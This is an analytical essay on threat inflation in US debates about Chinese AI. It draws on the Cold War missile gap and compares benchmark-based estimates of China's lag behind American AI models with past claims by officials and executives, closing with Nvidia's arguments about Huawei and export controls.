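# Threat Inflation and Institutional Incentives in Assessments of Chinese AI

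## What is threat inflation, and how can it be recognised?

Threat inflation is the practice of presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than an impartial reading of the evidence supports. Threat deflation is presenting it as smaller or more distant than the evidence supports. The term "threat inflation" came into popular use with the Iraq war of 2003, and people in the American debate about Chinese artificial intelligence now often accuse each other of both errors. Some say that China is about to overtake the United States and others say that it lags badly, and many of them stand to gain money, votes or a larger budget if the public believes them. Such a stake is a conflict of interest because it could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. Readers therefore have reason to check these claims, but a conflict of interest doesn't show whether a claim is true.

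Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell to Chinese customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build AI models and lobby over the rules that govern them. The Commerce Department administers most of the trade restrictions, the Defense Department buys AI from some of the same companies, and members of Congress hold hearings and draft bills. Think tanks, some of which take money from industry or government, supply much of the analysis that the others cite. The Chinese companies that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build models, and Huawei, whose chips compete with Nvidia's.

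A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. A model can be both. Several leading Chinese developers release their weights, while most of the strongest American models run only on servers that their developers control. Outsiders can gather evidence about an open-weight model by testing it on their own machines, but for a closed model they depend on the access that the developer grants.

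Much of the money depends on export controls, the US rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of certain chips, equipment or computing services to China. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department sharply restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes two interpretations of the restrictions. The department said that such items had helped China's military to modernise, for instance through supercomputer calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Some outside analysts thought the economic harm was far out of proportion to that concern, and one concluded that the US government aimed to stop China from becoming an economic peer.

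### The baseline

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied how George W. Bush's administration persuaded the American public that Iraq required a preventive war. He gives four marks of threat inflation, any one of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible;
- a consistent run of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another;
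- a double standard for intelligence, which favours the alarming reading;
- circular logic.

The second mark is a pattern of worst-case answers to unrelated questions. If four such questions each have a one-in-four chance of an alarming answer, all four answers will be alarming only once in 256 cases. An analyst who reports the worst on all four has therefore probably been guided by something other than the evidence. The fourth mark is circular reasoning. Kaufmann's example is the claim that Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions showed that he had banned weapons, when those alleged weapons were themselves the evidence of his intentions.

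*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines threat inflation more briefly, as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what disinterested analysis would justify. This definition requires intent. A looser definition, which considers only the gap between claim and evidence, is easier to apply because outsiders can rarely tell what a speaker intended. It also covers inflated claims made in good faith, which still mislead their audience.

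Either way, the definition depends on the word "disinterested". Without it, "inflated" would mean only "higher than the critic's own guess". The baseline also has to be what the evidence supported at the time. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has not exaggerated just because the day stays dry.

Realist scholars, as Thrall and Cramer describe them, doubt that anyone can tell threat inflation from reasonable caution. Leaders cannot read the intentions of other states, so they plan for the worst, and their caution looks like exaggeration only in hindsight. This argument seems right about intentions but is much less persuasive about things that people can count or test. In practice, disinterested experts are also scarce, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A usable baseline will often have to be a measurement, or the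 range of opinion among people with opposing interests.

### Capability, pace and intention

The sentence "China is winning the AI race" can mean that Chinese models perform as well as American ones today, that they are improving faster, or that Beijing intends to use AI to dominate others. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Claims about present capability are the easiest to check, at least for models that outsiders can run. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* relays a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that an adversary can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so draw rivals into pursuing abilities that nobody has. The warning applies to demonstrations and press releases. It applies less to an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, though the developer can still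 tune such a model to do well on a well-known test.

An estimate of the pace of progress requires at least two measurements on the same scale and an assumption that the trend will hold, so one impressive release is very little evidence of pace.

No benchmark measures intention. Kot's thesis is about how easily one state can tell whether another means to use a technology for civilian or military ends. This depends partly on the technology and partly, Kot argues, on how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. As both became harder to judge in China, US officials stopped trying to approve exports by end user and moved towards restricting exports to the whole country. Kot warns that a single case cannot establish the theory, but the mechanism explains how fear can grow without anyone exaggerating on purpose. When officials cannot rule out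 the worst use of a chip, they plan for it, and the plan then looks like evidence about China.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Declassified records document one inflated threat from the first forecast to the correction. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it put the first artificial satellites into orbit. In December American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, whose review forms the core of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

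The agencies then lowered their estimates, but not by enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the joint estimate of February 1960 with the numbers that analysts later worked out. The comparison counts launchers, because a missile is not a threat without one.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
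| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961 the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew almost nothing about its production and deployment. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described this evidence in February 1961 as "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the weapon was too important to leave out. Since the tests went well, they assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. But the tests gave little hint of a decision that Soviet leaders had apparently made in about 1958 to build only a few. The rocket was enormous, its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, and a better model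 was on the way.

Analysts looked for the launchers, and by April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed one, the test range. The agencies replied that this did not rule out more missiles, since U-2 spy planes had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union. That was partly fair, but Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a programme of the size in the forecasts would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of activity on that scale. The agencies should have lowered their forecasts further when they failed to find something so hard to hide. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, which suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error.

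Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The Corona programme returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better pictures showed launch complexes still under construction. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September the agencies cut their figure for current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which is among the State Department's historical documents. Accounts that debunk a threat can also misstate the record. The Bulletin article, which uses the missile gap as a warning about talk of an "AI gap", repeats Daniel Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, but that number comes from a later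 count for the middle of that year.

In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, identifies who gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The estimates served the Air Force's institutional interests and gave the Democrats an issue for the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy told television viewers that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. They also gave Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a deterrent without the expense of building the missiles. Thielmann notes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. He attributes much of the illusion to officials comparing what the Soviets could build with what the Americans planned to build.

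The agencies' forecasts do fit their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200. Parkinson and Potter remark that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. But interest explains why some agencies' forecasts were higher than others far better than it explains how wrong they all were. The Air Force's forecast of 185 for mid-1961 was within the joint estimate's range. The State Department's intelligence chief, who had no missile force to fund, also leaned towards the top of that range, and the Army and Navy's figure of about 140 was still 35 times the actual number. A panel of outside advisers twice pushed the assessment down, even though several of them came from missile contractors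 or the services' own missile programmes.

The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies mainly about Soviet intentions. It accepted in 1960 that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. But in its dissent, in the text that the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), it argued that they were seeking "decisive military superiority", and it based its forecast of 640 launchers on that aim. In September 1961, even after seeing the photographs, the Air Force's intelligence chief still argued for about 50 launchers. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He was inferring a weapon from a motive, which is half of the circular reasoning Kaufmann describes.

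### Telling the kinds of error apart

An overestimate can come from honest error, motivated reasoning, selective emphasis or deliberate exaggeration, and the missile gap provides a possible example of each.

In *What was the Missile Gap?* the CIA calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The best evidence for that verdict is that the analysts cut their own number sharply as soon as the photographs came in. People who err honestly also tend to overestimate at some times and underestimate at others, and they state their uncertainty before anyone forces them to.

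Motivated reasoning is harder to recognise, because the person believes what he says. Thrall and Cramer describe biases that protect the ego or justify past decisions, so that leaders who look self-serving can sincerely think they are serving the nation. Motivated reasoning shows in an uneven standard of proof. The Air Force dissented in favour of higher estimates in February 1960, June 1961 and September 1961, each time finding a reason why the new evidence mattered less than it seemed to. This fits motivated reasoning, though a stubborn but honest analyst might have dissented in the same way.

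Selective emphasis consists of true statements that together give a false picture. After the invasion of Iraq, an unnamed Bush administration official quoted by Kaufmann told a reporter that the administration had not lied about weapons and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Detecting selective emphasis requires comparing what a speaker said in public with everything they had read or heard. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, proposes such a test for Kennedy, which is to check whether his speeches about the missile gap changed after his intelligence briefing. The practice is common, and people who do it often believe their cause is good. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, writes of a "long tradition of overstatement" when governments prepare the public for sacrifice. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, finds appeals to fear in both American parties and uses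 China as one of her two examples.

Proving that someone exaggerated deliberately requires evidence that they knew better, which usually means a private record. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, but when his son asked why, he said the number mattered little: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." Such evidence is rare. Even with the archives open, Thielmann finds it difficult to reach a definite conclusion about the motives of the Air Force or the Democrats. The private records of people now making claims about Chinese AI are mostly closed, so critics can seldom establish why someone made a claim, even though they can often show that it goes beyond the evidence.

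### When the forecasts ran low

The same analysts who overestimated Soviet ICBMs underestimated the missiles that could reach Europe. In February 1960 they expected the two main shorter-range types to level off at 250 launchers. By September 1961 they thought the Soviets already had 250 to 300, and they expected 350 to 450 within two years, including a longer-range type. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, calculates that by 1963 this underestimate roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs. He blames ethnocentrism, since the Americans had assumed the Soviets would prioritise weapons aimed at America.

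Later ICBM forecasts erred in the other direction. Wohlstetter, a strategist who wanted to refute the belief that Washington always overestimates, collected 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972. This was a demanding test, because the secretary used these forecasts to defend his programmes and assured readers that his high figure exceeded the highest in the intelligence estimates. If interest alone drove the errors, the forecasts should have been too high. Wohlstetter found that they were systematically too low, and for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. The Soviet force had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and, by the American count, about 1,500 by October 1972.

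A former special assistant to President Eisenhower disagreed with Wohlstetter's conclusion, writing in The New York Review of Books that predictions of the Soviet threat had been "consistently exaggerated" for twenty years. The two may partly be discussing different things, since Wohlstetter counted missiles and bombers, and a "threat" also includes how a country intends to use them.

Wohlstetter also argues that an inflated threat does not always produce a stronger response, because a large enough danger makes resistance look futile. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, argued this way against a heavy missile defence. Similarly, people can use the claim that China has already caught up in AI to argue for tighter export controls, or for dropping them because they have failed. This makes it harder to guess the motive behind an inflated claim.

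## How far behind is China, and how have past claims compared?

Most general measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models six to eight months behind the best American ones. This lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Results on single tests vary much more, so someone who wants to call China close or distant can usually find one that fits. On one popular coding leaderboard, a Chinese model came first in July.

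### How to compute a lag

Measuring China's lag requires a common scale, because no single test covers everything a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed two points on it: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

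Epoch AI measures how far China lags behind the US by averaging its daily estimates since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model then available, finds the last day on which the best US model was no better, and counts the time between the two dates. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

Estimates of China's lag depend on which US release they count from. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The first US model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. Counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the last big US advance that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, gives eight and a half months. Both counts are defensible, and people seldom say which one they are using.

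Tiny score differences can also move the estimated lag by months. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94. Under the one-point rule, this counts as equal to GPT-5's 150, so the lag runs from November and comes to less than five months. Without the rule, GPT-5 is ahead by 0.06 points, so the lag runs from August and comes to eight months. Epoch's error ranges for the two models overlap almost completely, so nobody can say which is better.

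China's lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. Commentators tend to write about the lag just after it drops, so an average over many days is a better guide than the figure for the week of a big release.

Headlines often confuse a gap in scores with a lag in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. The meaning of such a percentage depends on where the scale starts, and a small gap can correspond to months of progress. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about 5% of the leaders' score. Epoch points out that 8 points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released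 more than eight months apart.

### The latest measurements

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. More recent estimates are close to that average. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

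In Epoch's comparison of open-weight with closed models, the gap is smaller, with the best open-weight models four months behind on average from January to late May 2026. Epoch uses a lenient rule to decide when an open-weight model has caught up. It randomly resamples its test results many times, recomputes the scores, and counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap would be six months. Epoch adds that even this may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

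The open-versus-closed lag can differ a lot from the US–China lag, but the two are easy to confuse because nearly all the leading Chinese models are now open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Epoch put the open-versus-closed lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and the average US–China lag at seven months for nearly the same period. The figures differ partly because they were calculated under different rules, and partly because American companies also release open-weight models. In July 2023 the best of these was Meta's Llama 2, which scored 113, compared with about 90 for Baichuan1-7B, an early Chinese model. Some Chinese models are also closed, such as the larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware mixes up the two lags. It cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind the frontier, then a few paragraphs later gives the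 same three to six months as the gap between "Eastern and Western frontier intelligence".

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few longer exercises. One of these is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was also below the cyber frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on that exercise was more than seven months. AISI gives the longer exercises less weight because it has only a few of them.

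AISI states that its cyber results can't be used to infer other capabilities. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* nonetheless used them as evidence about Chinese AI in general, and quoted a technology executive who said that what took ten months now takes four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one, while the midpoints fell from eight months to five and a half. AISI doesn't predict whether open-weight models will catch up with the big jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open-weight models in general four to eight months behind, but it relied on other organisations' data for that estimate.

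The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, publishes the most detailed evaluations of individual Chinese models. It uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

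On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

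The eight months depend heavily on a few tests. In mathematics DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every test. It was far behind on three others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |

CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. If only the nine tests it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro counted, these three would carry half the total weight. Developers have had little chance to train for PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, or for the puzzles, which are semi-private, and that is a good reason to take the results seriously. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could still conclude from the same results that the lag is much shorter. CAISI also estimated the hacking score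 from a sample of the tasks.

Artificial Analysis, a private company, ranks models on an Intelligence Index that averages several tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both scored 60 in August 2026, three points behind Claude Opus 5. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The measured gap grew from 3 points to 18 partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Otherwise, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be much weaker than the older Kimi K3. American companies had also released better models, and the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

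Ranks are even less informative. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index in July and ninth by mid-September. The model had not changed, but four American companies had released new ones.

Whether China is catching up also depends on the measure. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones grew slightly, from three months to four. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* used CAISI's chart of DeepSeek V4 Pro to report that China was losing ground according to the US government, but added that Artificial Analysis data showed a steady gap. Recent claims of a nine-month lag are forecasts. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months because of tighter export controls and new defences against distillation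 (training one model on the outputs of another). Nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag since these changes.

### One pair of models, many lags

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on some tests but not others. If the two models were equally capable, China was about four months behind.

| Who tested GLM-5.2, and on what | US model it resembled | Lag |
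|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The CAISI rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also compares them with Z.ai's claim. Z.ai could not have prepared for PortBench, the private programming test. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, and Opus 4.6 had scored 60% that spring. So on that test, GLM-5.2 had not caught up with Opus 4.6, let alone passed Opus 4.7.

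CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall in the spring and that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in the summer. Some of that two-month improvement may come from a change of tests, because the July assessment lists no abstract puzzles, which were among DeepSeek's worst results.

Whether a comparison includes closed models matters even more. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it. If so, the United States was behind China among models that anyone can download. This is the relevant comparison for a business that wants to run a model on its own computers, but it would be misleading in an argument about which country has the most powerful AI.

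All these lags are measured from the day a US company released its model, but companies have working models before release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Alibaba released a strong Qwen model, slightly below o3 on Epoch's index, that July, three months after o3's release and seven months after its announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows how long Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 existed before release. If GPT-5.2 existed for three months before release, CAISI's six-month lag for GLM-5.2 becomes nine months, while someone who trusts Z.ai's account can still say "under three". Chinese companies presumably also have unreleased models, so a fair comparison of internal dates would need unpublished information from companies in both countries.

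Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, produced an even wider spread. It ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, so it had no lag on that test. Moonshot also published results on 35 tests of its own choosing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

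### Who runs the yardsticks

A developer that tests its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. The others have weaker ones.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's September 2025 press release on CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, opened with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who thanked the president and declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder suspects a political agenda behind CAISI's results. Readers have reason to be careful, particularly because outsiders can't check the private tests.

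Still, the later evaluations seem to reflect more than a wish to please the secretary. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. According to the 2025 press release, DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper on five of seven tests. After testing another Chinese model in November 2025, CAISI wrote that the model's release showed growing depth in China's AI sector. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 had the cyber skills of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. Readers can use CAISI's numbers without accepting "far behind," which is Lutnick's own wording.

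AISI belongs to the British government, which has less at stake in a ranking of America and China. But its job includes warning about the risks of AI, and a short lag makes those warnings more urgent, because AISI presents the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. AISI and CAISI also work together, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent of each other.

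After criticism, the non-profit Epoch AI acknowledged in early 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. This arrangement could help OpenAI on one of the dozens of tests in the index, but it can't explain why Chinese models also trail Anthropic's and Google's. Epoch publishes its scores and method, so critics can recompute the lag under a different rule.

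Artificial Analysis can change every model's score by choosing different tests, as the jump between August and November shows, so it makes sense to compare scores only within one version of its index. Changing the tests isn't evidence of bias, because companies that run rankings have to replace tests once the best models get nearly everything right.

These organisations have different owners and interests, yet their general results for 2026 mostly show a lag of four to eight months. If one were badly biased, its number would probably stand out. But they share some public tests, so they could all be wrong in the same direction if those tests miss something important.

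### Past claims against the measurements

The table compares well-known claims with later measurements. "Too strong" means the claim overstated China's strength, and "too weak" means the claim understated it. Extreme claims become well known more easily, so the table can't show how often experts are wrong.

| Date | Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI: China has begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No public evidence of one | Unsupported |
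| March 2021 | Commission chaired by Eric Schmidt: China's progress "should concern all Americans" | None could settle it | Too vague |
| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, former Air Force software chief: the contest is already over | Every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American | Too strong |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: the US is two to three years ahead | 14 months at most | Too weak |
| December 2024 | Schmidt: China has caught up in the last six months | The lag shrank but was never under 4 months | Too strong, but right about the trend |
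| January 2025 | Many commentators: DeepSeek R1 shows that China has caught up | Never under 4 months | Too strong |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser: China is "three to six months" behind | 7 months on average | Slightly too strong |
| September 2025 | Lutnick: DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | 7 months on average for China | Too vague |
| June 2026 | Elon Musk: a Chinese model will equal Anthropic's Fable in early 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
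| June 2026 | Tang Jie of Z.ai: it "won't take that long" | No independent match by November 2026 | Open |

The New Yorker reported that Altman privately told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats the account. One official later concluded of Altman's claim that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though this is one person's opinion about his motive.

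In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Altman could have been exaggerating something real. But Transformer finds no mention of AGI in China's main AI strategy and no move by the government to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a project on that scale would need. A secret programme is still possible, but as with the Soviet missiles in 1960, a huge programme is harder to hide than a small one, and nine years have passed. Transformer itself argues that people have overstated the race, and it discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

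Chaillan had just resigned from the Air Force when he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. That forecast runs until at least 2036. He was also talking about how quickly armed forces adopt software, which Epoch's index doesn't measure. But he also said the contest was already decided, which was wrong at least for AI models, since by Epoch's measure every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States.

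Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, erred in both directions within a year. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two to three years, when Epoch's figure was about 14 months and would soon fall. That December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. He deserves some credit for changing his mind when the evidence changed, a month before most people noticed.

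DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The surprise was partly about how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained the model. But it also showed that many people still believed China was years behind, which already overestimated the gap in May 2024.

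Many then made the opposite mistake and said that China had caught up. R1 looked closer to the frontier than it was because most people couldn't use o3 in January, though OpenAI had announced it a month before R1 appeared. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scores 146.8. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours still puts Chinese models about six months behind.

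Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian's explanation is that many are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock and suspect that the tests miss a hidden Chinese advantage. That suspicion isn't foolish, since tests can miss things, but it becomes a problem when no result could remove it.

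In June 2025, Sacks said China was three to six months behind. He was correcting the old belief that it was years behind, and his estimate was much closer. The upper end of his range is a month below Epoch's average. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of that year. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks elsewhere as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead", and that "every month counts". Each of his ranges can be checked, but together they span three to nine months, which would cover nearly all the general measurements in this debate.

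Hindustan Times reports the exchange between Musk and Tang. When Musk made his forecast, Fable was the most advanced American model, so "early 2027" implied a lag of roughly seven to nine months. That is about the usual lag or slightly longer, so the forecast is less alarming than it sounds. Tang's reply requires a shorter lag than usual. Kimi K3 ranked behind Claude Fable 5 in July, and even on Moonshot's own tests it won only 12 of 35 comparisons. Neither man named a test to settle the matter, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so each could later claim to have been right. Both run companies that compete with Anthropic. Z.ai is unprofitable and must keep raising money, which gives Tang a reason to sound confident, but investors will be able to see whether he was right.

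## What do chip sellers gain from warnings about Huawei?

Warnings about Huawei help Nvidia argue that it should be allowed to sell in China, a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects to reach $50 billion. Nvidia tells Washington that export controls push Chinese customers to Huawei. This argument is more persuasive when Huawei looks stronger. In 2025, Nvidia gave the US government a report forecasting that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year, five times as many as US officials thought it could make. Even a million Huawei chips would have had only about a fifteenth of the computing power of the chips Nvidia made that year.

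### The case against the controls

Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, so if they can't buy Nvidia's, they will buy Huawei's, even if Huawei's are no better. The revenue would pay for Huawei's research and new production lines. Chinese engineers would write their software for Huawei's chips, and after a few years they would have little reason to switch back. With a large home market, Huawei could then sell abroad. The United States would lose the revenue and its influence over the developers who decide which chips the next generation of software runs on.

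Combs, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, describes this as the company's long-held position. Some evidence supports that position. Hindustan Times cites a Chinese broker's estimate that Huawei had a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers together could supply nearly 90% of that market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

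At least in the short run, the weak step in this argument is the claim that Huawei will grow if Nvidia loses sales. Huawei relies on a state-backed manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), whose capacity is limited and slow to expand. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it won't sell more when Nvidia leaves. In July 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors the Chinese Communist Party for the House, argued that banning the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese chips because Chinese companies couldn't produce them at anything like Nvidia's scale.

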